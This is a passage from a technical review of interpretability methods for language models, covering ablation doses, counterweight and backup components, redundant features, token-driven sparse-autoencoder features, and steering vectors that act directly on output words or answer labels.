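A dose of +1 leaves the model intact. At 0, the core's activation is halfway between its values on the two prompts and carries no information about the verdict. At −1, the core has its activation from the partner prompt and signals the opposite verdict at full strength.

Suppose the core's activation is 4 on one prompt and 1 on its partner, so m = 2.5. On the first prompt, Δ = −3, and zero ablation gives λ = 2(2.5 − 0)/(−3), or about −1.67. On the partner, Δ = +3, so λ is about +1.67.

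| Replacement | Dose on the first prompt | Dose on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Mean over the dataset, here 2 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| The other prompt's activation (swap) | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −1.67 | +1.67 |

The swap tests what happens when the core signals the wrong verdict at its natural strength. Mean ablation comes fairly close to testing what happens when the core gives no signal. Zero ablation reverses the signal on the first prompt and makes it stronger than any natural one, and it exaggerates the correct signal on the partner prompt.

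The dose also varies from pair to pair. If the two activations were 3 and 2.5, replacing the 3 with the same mean of 2 would give a dose of −3, because the two activations are so close together. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, some mean ablations reached a dose of magnitude 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements is about equally likely to pick a donor with the same verdict, which gives a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing, or one with the opposite verdict, which gives a dose near −1.

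The invented team's first feature had an average peak of 6 in texts with rechecking and 2 in texts without it. If we treat these averages as a pair, zero ablation gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2. So the team pushed the feature well below its level when the model isn't rechecking.

### Counterweights and relays

With the core at a chosen dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what each later direction contributed. They replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, with the partner's core moved by the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. The fall, E, is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They found that

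E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes at dose 0, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core's signal. A direction with positive γ is called a relay, because it passes the signal on, and one with negative γ is called a counterweight.

A counterweight with own = −0.5 and γ = −1 contributes −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 in the intact model, so it opposes the right verdict. After a swap it contributes −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, so it supports the right verdict. The direction pushes against the core in both cases, but after the swap the core signals the wrong verdict, so pushing against it helps the right one. This change can be mistaken for a rescue.

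A constant replacement can't produce such a reversal on average. At the mean-ablation doses in the table, the counterweight contributes −0.17 on the first prompt and −0.83 on the partner, for an average of −0.5. Zero ablation gives the same average if the linear relationship extends that far. Both ablations remove the part of the contribution that depends on the core and leave "own".

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses +1, 0 and −1, with one slope per direction and separate intercepts for true and false statements. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, their criterion for following the law. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They then tested the lines at doses +½ and −½, which they had not used in the fit. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model, with a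 median error of 9% of a direction's range.

A component can appear to compensate for an ablation because it opposes the verdict less, not because a backup has switched on. One Qwen neuron, summed over the true and false statements, contributed −5.7 to the verdict in the intact model and −1.0 after a full swap. It supported the verdict only at a dose of −3, well outside the natural range.

They also tested the published circuit in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and labelled the heads. Two name movers in layer 9 served as the core, which left ten heads in layers 10 and 11 that the swap could affect. Seven of these followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup name movers. Head 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues had studied, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

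Head 11.10 did not follow the law at first, because its response fell and then rose as the dose changed. This head reads the core largely through head 10.7, which was free to vary. When Ahmad and colleagues included head 10.7 in the core, head 11.10's response became closer to a straight line, and the R² of the fit rose from 0.41 to 0.97. The other two exceptions, both backup name movers, showed no measurable response to the swap.

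### How far the new account reaches

The dose account explains how a model can compensate for ablations without having developed a mechanism specifically for that purpose. Under this account, counterweights, which push the answer down, are active in ordinary use, perhaps for the hedging that Wang and colleagues suggested, and the compensation is a by-product. The account also fits one of McGrath and colleagues' results well. At layer 23 of their 32-layer model, the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation, and almost all of that compensation came from MLP blocks that pushed the answer down less after the ablation.

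It can even explain some heads that seem inactive until an ablation. If own = 0.1 and γ = −0.1, the two terms cancel and the head contributes nothing in the intact model, but after a swap it contributes 0.2. The lack of a contribution before the ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head has switched on.

Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw may have a similarly simple source, because they used resample ablation, in which the size of the change varies with the randomly chosen replacement. But Ahmad and colleagues haven't shown that this accounts for the noise on general text. They studied one true/false task, at the single token where the model answers, while Rushing and Nanda covered a million tokens of varied text. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but it may explain more elsewhere.

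They selected directions whose unembedding projections promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", because these are easy to read. Compensation could also run through directions with no readable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence of how common either is in a whole model.

The evidence for a straight line is weaker than the evidence for a smooth response. The two extra doses lie between doses already in the fit, and a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted them with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Allowing for the curve barely changes the slopes, so the line is still a useful approximation. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the law no longer applies. Zero ablation can fall outside the range where the law holds, as it did in the example. The count of seven heads also depends somewhat on the convention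 for choosing replacement values. All ten passed under a different convention, though the predictions at new doses were then less accurate.

Ahmad and colleagues accept that real backups, which respond only after an ablation, may exist in other settings. The counterweight account is convincing for their true/false task and for most of the GPT-2 circuit, but Rushing and Nanda's conclusion seems the safer default for language models in general.

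The meaning of a null result depends on whether later components act as counterweights or backups. Counterweights that cancel a feature's signal also cancel it in the intact model, so the ablation fairly measures the feature's net effect. If a backup switches on, the feature was contributing to the behaviour in the intact model, and the backup masks this contribution. Researchers can distinguish the two by setting the feature to several strengths within its natural range and measuring what later components contribute at each. A counterweight's contribution changes steadily, while that of a backup with a threshold stays flat and then rises.

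### Two features that can each do the job

An ablation can also produce a null result without any compensation if two features are redundant. Suppose the model rechecks its work if either feature A or feature B is active, and both are. Ablating only one of them doesn't stop the rechecking, because the other is enough to cause it. The remaining feature's activation doesn't have to change.

The control is to ablate the two features separately and then together. Suppose the invented team uses a reliable count of rechecks, which falls by 9 when both features are gone. The separate results show how the features combine:

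| Arrangement | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes independently | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Both are necessary | 9 | 9 | 9 |

One number summarises the comparison:

interaction = drop without both − drop without A − drop without B

The interaction is 0 when the features contribute independently, +9 when either feature is enough and −9 when both are necessary. A positive interaction doesn't prove redundancy, because a backup that switches on after A is ablated gives the same pattern. Researchers therefore also need to check whether B's contribution changes when they ablate A. Removing two features also disturbs the model more than removing one, which could itself cause the drop. Ablating A together with an unrelated feature of similar size gives a fairer comparison.

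Ahmad and colleagues ran a version of this control in the three models with two core neurons. Changing both neurons moved the later directions more than changing either one, and at low doses by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when the other is ablated. An experiment on one neuron at a time would have underestimated how much the later directions depend on the pair.

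Joint ablation is hard to use without some idea of which features can compensate for one another. A list of 100 candidates contains 4,950 pairs, and a dictionary of 32,768 features contains about 537 million. If any one of three features is enough to produce the behaviour, ablating any two of them will still show no effect.

Factual recall in language models seems to involve many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested facts by switching neurons off and found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons. So if a model still names the author of the fourth Gospel after losing one neuron, that neuron may well still have contributed to the original answer.

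A model can have this robustness without backups or even redundancy. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 3 logits, and twenty neurons each add 0.25 to that lead. The model can lose any eleven of them and still answer correctly. Ablating any one neuron alone would therefore leave accuracy unchanged, but its contribution would be visible in the logits.

Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. Researchers can therefore start with neurons whose outputs relate to the fact and ablate them together, instead of searching through every possible combination.

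## Features that respond to words rather than to the behaviour

The controls described so far apply after researchers have chosen a feature to ablate, but researchers can also choose the wrong feature. The hypothetical team used a contrast to choose its feature, and this method can select a detector for the word "wait" instead of a feature that causes rechecking. A feature is token-driven if certain words activate it whether or not the behaviour they usually accompany is present.

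### Why a contrast favours vocabulary

Cohen's d is highest for features that are active in most of the texts showing a behaviour and in few others. A common word can meet that condition more easily than a particular kind of reasoning can. Suppose a feature is either on, with an activation of 1, or off. It is on in a share p of the reasoning texts and a share q of the others. With equally many texts in both groups,

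d = (p − q) / √( [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / 2 )

A feature that detects the word "wait" and is active in 60% of the reasoning texts and 5% of the others has a Cohen's d of 1.45. A feature that perfectly represents proof by contradiction has a d of only 0.47 if 10% of the reasoning texts and none of the others use such a proof. In most of the main experiments by Ma and colleagues, the 100 top-ranked features had an average d between 0.7 and 1.04, so the proof feature might well not have been among them.

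The choice of comparison texts also affects which features score well. Ma and colleagues took their reasoning texts from worked solutions to 1,000 hard maths problems, or from 6,000 general questions with written-out reasoning. The other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The two groups differ in subject, formality and how often the writer uses "I", so a feature that responds to any of these could score well. For the same model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared on both the maths list and the general list. The lists should overlap more if they contain features for reasoning in general, although maths may also require different kinds of reasoning.

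The hypothetical team's contrast is better because both groups contain maths solutions by the same model, but it still can't separate rechecking from the words that introduce it.

### Why sparse autoencoders keep a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent the word better than the reasoning. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a v_1 + b g

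Here v_1 is the direction of a cue that every reasoning text shares, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, and b sets its size. The components of g are random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The SAE's dictionary contains exactly these k directions, all at right angles, so the SAE could reproduce h perfectly without a sparsity penalty, and any loss must come from that penalty.

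With a penalty of λ‖z‖₁ on the SAE's activations z, the best solution shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is a single large component, so it loses only λ/2. The varied content consists of many components with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), and as k grows, nearly all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on the squared length that survives:

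E‖z_varied‖² ≤ b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u

u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.1. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its squared length. The exact formula in the proof gives these figures for the rest:

| Directions the varied content is spread over | Typical size of a component | Squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 15% |
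| 400 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 0.04% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest components. They use the model to motivate their experiments and don't present it as a full account of how SAEs train.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the varied content is spread evenly across the 900 directions. If each piece of reasoning instead lay along one direction, that component would have size 1, and the SAE would keep it just as it keeps the cue. The dictionary could then contain a feature for each kind of reasoning. But each feature would be active in only a few texts, like the one for proof by contradiction, and a contrast would still rank the cue above them.

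### Inserting the words without the reasoning

Because a high d can come from vocabulary, Ma and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and try to refute it. On their definition, a genuine reasoning feature has to meet all three of these criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning specificity | The feature is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text | Ranking by Cohen's d |
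| Non-spurious correlation | The feature stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" | Token injection and counterexamples |
| Semantic invariance | The feature's activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic | Paraphrases |

Token injection starts by finding the tokens that activate a feature. For each token that occurs at least five times in the reasoning texts, Ma and colleagues average the feature's activation, then rank the tokens by this average. They choose three from the top ten and insert them into a 64-token passage of ordinary text, either at the start, at intervals, or in place of randomly chosen words. Other versions, which bring the total to eight, insert short sequences of tokens, or tokens together with the words that often come before them.

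The test records the feature's highest activation in each of 500 passages with the insertion and 500 without it, then computes Cohen's d between the two groups, here called d_inj. The version of the insertion with the largest effect determines the feature's class. The feature is token-driven if d_inj is 0.8 or above, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5. Features with smaller or statistically insignificant effects are classed as context-dependent.

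The invented team's feature peaks at 2 on average in texts without rechecking, with a standard deviation of 2. If inserting "wait", "hmm" and "actually" raised the average to 5 without changing the standard deviation, d_inj would be 1.5, and the feature would be token-driven.

Ma and colleagues ran the test in 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, dataset or ranking method. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly to injection in the 14 main configurations, and between 43% and 96% did in the other eight. Many of these effects were modest. Of the 1,400 candidates pooled from the main configurations, 44% were token-driven, 12% were partially token-driven, 18% were weakly token-driven and 26% were context-dependent. In two older Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of the candidates were fully token-driven.

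Choosing the best of eight versions favours large effects, but it can't explain these results. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so chance alone would rarely produce a d of even 0.2.

A more serious problem is that the baseline is unaltered passages. Inserting three stray tokens makes a passage odd, and some features may respond to the oddness. In the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compared ways of inserting the tokens, putting them at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of features. Inserting three equally common tokens that don't normally activate the feature would show how much of the effect comes from the disruption.

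How closely the inserted words reproduce a feature's normal response also matters. In the main configuration where injection moved the fewest features (45%), the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning, so injection closed 94% of the gap. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning, so injection closed only 36% of that gap. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the average.

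### Counterexamples and paraphrases

For features that injection barely activated, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for subtler triggers. They tested up to 20 such features per configuration. They gave Gemini each feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activated the feature, with the activation at each token. Gemini then proposed what the feature detects.

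Next, Gemini writes five passages that fit the proposal but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the original reasoning. If the feature's peak activation on the original texts is 10, a passage without reasoning counts as a false positive when it activates the feature above 5. A paraphrase counts as a false negative when the activation stays below 0.5. The process stops after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then decides whether the feature is genuine or a confound.

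One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on reasoning about how to explain image captioning. Gemini proposed that the feature detects sentences that begin with a purpose ("To reach…") and continue with words such as "first", "then" and "need". Directions for tourists walking to a temple activated it strongly, but a paraphrase of the image-captioning text without those constructions did not. Another feature was active on text that broke a calculation into separate parts, and also on a description of someone packing china by wrapping the plates "separately" and the cups "individually".

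None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations was judged genuine, nor were any of the 126 tested in the others. Most seemed to respond to planning phrases, formal writing or technical vocabulary.

### How much the tests rule out

These results are good evidence that a high d doesn't justify calling a feature a "reasoning feature". They are much weaker evidence on whether the features take part in reasoning, because injection measures only what activates a feature. A feature that a few words can activate may still affect the model's reasoning.

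A feature that detects the word "wait" could be a necessary step in rechecking. A reasoning model takes its own output as input, so writing "wait" may lead later layers to recheck the last few steps, and this feature could be the link between the two. It would fail the second criterion, since "wait" in a recipe would also activate it, but ablating it would still reduce rechecking. Ma and colleagues note that a feature may respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, and that a model may spread reasoning over many features. Their tests would reject the mixed feature and could miss reasoning that is spread over many features.

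The criteria are strict, and some of the counterexamples depend on how one defines reasoning. Directions to a temple are a plan, so a feature for step-by-step planning ought to be active on them. The paraphrases have a similar problem. In one original text, the writer works out that subtraction is needed to solve a problem in which Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. The paraphrase, which begins "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic", keeps the logic but summarises the method instead of showing someone working out what to do. A feature for deciding on the next step could reasonably be inactive on it. The excerpts used to find the candidates were also only 64 tokens long, so a text could state a plan but often had no room to carry it out.

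Gemini could try up to 50 passages and 50 paraphrases per feature, and it also judged the results. With that many attempts, it might find exceptions for almost any feature. Running the same procedure on a feature with an undisputed meaning, such as one for French text, would show whether any feature can pass.

The steering experiment doesn't settle the matter. Ma and colleagues took the three highest-ranked features from one layer of Gemma-3-12B and added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. They then measured accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

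| Model | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Steered with feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Steered with feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Steered with feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, but one feature cut GPQA accuracy by almost two thirds, to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. That suggests a strong intervention caused general damage, which is not evidence that the feature has no role in reasoning. A failure to improve accuracy wouldn't be evidence of that either, since a feature can be necessary for reasoning even if amplifying it doesn't help.

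The invented team could test its feature better by combining rewording with ablation. It could collect solutions in which the model rechecks its work without writing "wait", perhaps by banning the word during generation. If the feature is inactive in those solutions, the model can recheck its work without it. If the feature is active and ablating it makes the model recheck less often, the feature is unlikely to be just a detector for the word "wait".

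### Selecting features by reasoning words

Some researchers deliberately use vocabulary to find features. According to Ma and colleagues, *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of words associated with reasoning and looks for features that are selectively active on them. This is reasonable if the words mark the moments when a model reasons. But because the method selects features by their activity on words, it can also select a feature that only detects one word on the list.

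Ma and colleagues used the SAE from that study, which covers one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Injection affected 77% of the candidates drawn from the maths texts and 59% of those drawn from the general questions. None of the 40 remaining features they tested passed. The result casts doubt on the features Galichin and colleagues selected, but Ma and colleagues did not test those features directly, because they chose candidates by their own contrast.

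Vocabulary can also guide selection through a feature's output. Fang and colleagues (2026) choose features that strongly raise the logits of reasoning words. Troitskii and colleagues do something similar in their study of the activations just before "wait". Their features came from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, here the DeepSeek reasoning model and its base version. They ranked the features by this estimate:

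contribution of feature j ≈ a_j (v_j · ∇M)

M is the total probability that the next token is any spelling of "wait", and the gradient ∇M is the rate at which M changes with each entry of the residual stream. The product approximates the effect of setting a_j to zero, without a separate run of the model for each feature. Troitskii and colleagues averaged this product over 620 texts, each cut off just before its first "wait".

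The text is cut off before the model first writes "wait", so a feature can't score well by detecting an earlier "wait". However, the ranking favours features that make the model write the word, whether or not they affect the reasoning that follows. In other texts, the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" were mostly active on "wait" and "But", so many of them seem to respond to such words as well as promote them. Some of the 50 that lowered it most were active at the end of the reasoning, one on the final full stop and another on the answer.

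Troitskii and colleagues steered with four features on 100 maths problems, during the first 100 tokens of each solution. The unsteered model solved 81%. With the three features that lower the probability of "wait", accuracy was between 79% and 84%, which is within the noise for 100 problems. The fourth, which raises that probability, reduced accuracy to 61%. All four made solutions longer, by a median of 21% to 45%. A language model also rated how well each steered text showed the intended reasoning pattern. Its scores ranged from 31 to 83, which Troitskii and colleagues think were too low.

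Some features that researchers find through a word affect more than that word, although longer solutions alone don't show this, since a disturbed model could also ramble. Ma and colleagues measured what activates features, while Troitskii and colleagues measured the effects of adding them. Their findings are compatible because a feature could respond to particular tokens and still change the reasoning.

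### What activates a feature and what it writes

An SAE feature can respond to one concept and write another because it uses separate vectors for reading and writing. Its row of the matrix W_enc determines which inputs activate it, and its direction v_j determines what it adds to the residual stream. Training fits both vectors but doesn't require them to represent the same concept. A feature could detect "wait" and write a signal that leads later layers to recheck, or detect an inconsistency in a calculation and write a signal that makes "wait" more likely. Injection tests would classify the first feature as token-driven and might not change the second's activation, yet ablating the first could affect rechecking more.

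The same distinction applies to neurons. Shone and Dunlap give an example from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where one neuron adds "John" both when the model has to complete the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Passwords and the Bible have little in common, so the neuron looks incoherent judged by its inputs alone. An automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John.

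The sign of the activation also matters. In this model, a gate controls how much of each neuron's output gets through. This neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the opposite of its fixed vector. A researcher who looked only at the passages with the highest positive activations would miss those where the neuron has an effect.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output may therefore be easier to describe than the inputs that activate it, and the same may be true of SAE features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites a finding by Arad and colleagues that features scoring well on describing their inputs rarely score well on influencing outputs.

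Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether labels based on activating texts predict the effects of steering. In Qwen3-1.7B, they labelled a feature "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on texts that opened with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then asked the model questions such as whether it is sentient, and steered with the feature at five strengths. Each percentage comes from 96 answers:

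| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Going by the label, adding the direction should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. At +500 the model instead began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. It also became very repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 answers passed a check for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. At +1000 it repeated the contemplative phrases in a loop.

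A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gave more coherent results. Steering at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Of the answers, 88.9% passed the same check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the texts in which the feature is normally active, not everything that steering along its direction does.

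This is a convincing warning, but the Gemma case is weaker than it looks. Subtracting a disclaimer direction should reduce disclaimers, so only what replaced them is surprising. The Qwen result does conflict with the label, but damage from the intervention could explain much of it. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features, they found no further coherent switches, because the text had usually degenerated by the time the intervention was strong enough to change its style. Their study doesn't show how often labels fail in this way.

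Researchers can reduce the risk by checking both what activates a feature and what it contributes to the output before they select it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and those neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests also checking a feature's connections to later parts of the model, since these predict whether steering with the feature will change behaviour.

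## Interventions that change the output words directly

Ablating a feature can also lower the logit of "wait" through the direct path and leave the earlier computation unchanged. Checking what activates the feature can't rule out this confound.

### How removing a direction lowers a word's logit

The simplest case is a direction u that a researcher removes after the last layer, leaving out the rescaling step. The logit of token t is w_t·h, where w_t is the token's unembedding vector. Replacing h with h − (h·u)u changes it to

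new logit = w_t·h − (h·u)(w_t·u)

so the logit shifts by −(h·u)(w_t·u). If h·u = 3 and w_t·u = 0.8, it falls by 2.4. Suppose the other logits stay the same. The token's odds then shrink by a factor of e^2.4, or about 11, so a token with a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) drops to about 8%. No earlier computation has changed, since only the unembedding comes after the removal. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for steering in a simplified model, where adding a direction multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor.

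The effect of a given shift depends on how likely the token already was. A fall of 2.4 takes a token from 95% to 63%, so a program that always picks the most likely token would still write it. But if "wait" has a 50% chance at every point where the model might write it, the same fall would cut the count from 12 to about 2 per 1,000 words, which is more than the entire drop the invented team published.

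Removing a direction also changes the divisor in the rescaling step, which complicates this formula. With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), removing u shortens the stream from 5 to 4, which makes every remaining logit 25% larger. If the only other candidate token started with the same logit and has no overlap with u, the gap between the two becomes 3 instead of 2.4, and the first token's probability falls to about 5% instead of 8%. This correction is small when the direction makes up little of the stream's length.

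For some neurons, though, the divisor accounts for most of the effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which have little direct influence on the logits but change the model's confidence by changing the divisor. Holding the divisor fixed made a large difference to the measured effects of six entropy neurons but no significant difference to those of 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that this mechanism is absent in versions of GPT-2 that work without the rescaling step.

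When researchers remove the direction at an earlier layer, the formula gains a second term. With Δ for the resulting change in everything that later layers add to the stream,

change in logit = −(h·u)(w_t·u) + w_t·Δ

The first term is the direct path and the second is the indirect path. The invented team could measure them separately. To measure the direct path, it would let every layer run on the intact stream and subtract (h·u)u just before the final rescaling step. To measure the indirect path, it would remove the direction at the usual layer and add (h·u)u back just before the same rescaling step. Suppose "wait" falls from 12 to 4 uses per 1,000 words when the team changes only the direct path, and from 12 to 11 when it changes only the indirect path. Most of the published drop would then come from a direct change to the word's logit.

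A large indirect effect wouldn't prove that the feature drives rechecking, because later layers might use the feature only to raise the logit of "wait" further.

### A vector that works through the first word

A steering vector added at the last layer can affect the output only through the direct path. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector for one layer at a time, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap in maths accuracy between the base model and full training.

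Much of this vector's effect may come from promoting a single output word rather than from improving reasoning. Its direction was closest to that of the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37, and it changed probabilities mainly at the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the model without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

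The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its last-layer vector had a cosine similarity of at most 0.12 with any token and closed only a modest part of the gap. The vector mostly raised the probability of "Step" as the first word. With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked even better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbed later words.

This result shows that directly changing one word can affect the reasoning that follows. A feature that only promotes "wait" could likewise influence rechecking, but a prompt or a change to the logits could have the same effect.

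The same kind of vector, added one layer earlier, affected the output both directly and through the final layer. Sinii and colleagues compared this with adding the Qwen vector after the final layer, where it could only act directly. There it did about as well as the last-layer vector. Passing it through the final layer's MLP block raised accuracy further, while the attention patterns hardly mattered. The full vector also promoted words about procedure, such as "calculations" in place of "solution".

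### A repair that only changed the label

A vector can also improve a benchmark score by pushing the model towards one answer. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis. The model almost never recognised contradictions. It correctly judged that "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it also judged that "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice". In one set of 16,384 questions, it missed all 4,957 contradictions.

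Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from 100 contradiction questions that the model answered correctly after seeing examples and 100 that it got wrong. They subtracted the average activation on the failures from the average on the successes, and added the result at layer 13 of 16 while the model wrote its answer. When they applied the vector only to contradiction questions, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%. Accuracy on the other questions did not fall, because the vector was never applied to them.

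The method for building the vector confounded success with the label, because the model answered "contradiction" in every success and "entailment" in every failure. The difference between the two groups' averages would therefore contain the difference between the labels, whether or not it also contained anything about sound reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels within each group, but that requires failures on entailment questions, and this model had very few.

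To find out what the vector did, they used a test they call Cross-Rule Transfer:

1. Find related rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate, and which use the same answer labels.
2. Apply the vector to every question about those rules.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, and count how many errors consist of the label that the vector was meant to promote.
4. If accuracy collapses and these errors dominate, treat the vector as a push towards a label.

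On 500 artificial entailment questions, the vector cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% and raised the number of questions the model wrongly called contradictions from 2 to 298. A model that had learned to detect contradictions should have kept answering these questions correctly. A vector built from failures on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, also lowered accuracy, to 35.4% on MNLI questions that the model had been at least 95% accurate on.

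Yuan and Vlachos then replaced the vector with a logit bias, a constant added to the label's logit. They chose 3 to match the shift the vector produced. On three other reasoning benchmarks, with 100 questions each, the bias and the vector gave identical accuracies of 50%, 29% and 46%.

With the vector, the model answered "contradiction" to every question in all three benchmarks, so any intervention strong enough to force that answer would get identical scores. The comparison shows that a bias is enough to reproduce the result, but not that the vector and the bias work the same way inside the model.

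A more informative test steers separate parts of the answer. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering only the label token recovered all the contradictions, while steering only the reasoning recovered none. The vector therefore had no useful effect on the reasoning text.

The evidence for a direct path is incomplete. Three layers come after layer 13, and Yuan and Vlachos didn't measure the angle between the vector and the labels' unembedding vectors. They also write that no steering strength restored contradiction detection without destroying performance on entailment, but their table shows 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. Accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength they used. An appendix suggests that these scores come from contradiction questions alone. If so, they don't show how weaker steering affects entailment questions.

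The main result also comes from one model with about a billion parameters. Qwen-3.5-9B was only 45.2% accurate on the entailment rules, far below the threshold for the test. Its vector raised accuracy to 74.2% by reducing false contradictions from 270 to 129. This fits a label push in the opposite direction, towards "entailment", but better reasoning would also have raised the score, so the result can't distinguish the two.

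Yuan and Vlachos found that steering a distilled DeepSeek model improved the format of its answers by making it print the expected template with a label in it. The unsteered model scored between 0% and 6% on the three benchmarks, mostly because it didn't give its answer in the required form. With the steering vector, it scored between 94% and 100%. Even when Yuan and Vlachos accepted a label anywhere in the text, the unsteered model scored only 12% on one benchmark, because it often repeated itself at length or wrote unrelated text.

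### Changing which letter stands for an answer

In a multiple-choice test, a vector that raises the logit of "C" will look like a vector for whatever option C stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the two kinds of vector with a method called Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected, and assigned these labels to A, B and C. From activations just before the answer, they built vectors that favour one label over another, such as "expected" over "taboo".

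Finally, they froze the vectors and reassigned the letters. If "expected" moves from C to A, a vector for the meaning should now favour A, while a vector for the letter should still favour C. The table gives the average shift in log probability towards the target and away from its rival, with the effect of random vectors subtracted:

| Meaning of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
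|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, both explanations predict the same result. With all five new assignments, the vectors followed the letter more than the meaning, and in two they pushed against the intended meaning.

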